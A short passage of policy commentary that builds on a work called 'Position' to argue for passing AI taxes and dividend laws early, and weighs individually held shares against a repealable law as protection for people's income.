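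*Position* urges governments to pass taxes on AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It makes sense to pass a law on dividends early too, since workers have more bargaining power while the economy still needs them. A later Congress could repeal that law, but shares that people held in their own names would be harder to take back because the government would owe compensation for them. Those shares would protect people's income more than their influence, since millions of small shareholders without voting rights couldn't stop a president from misusing the lab.
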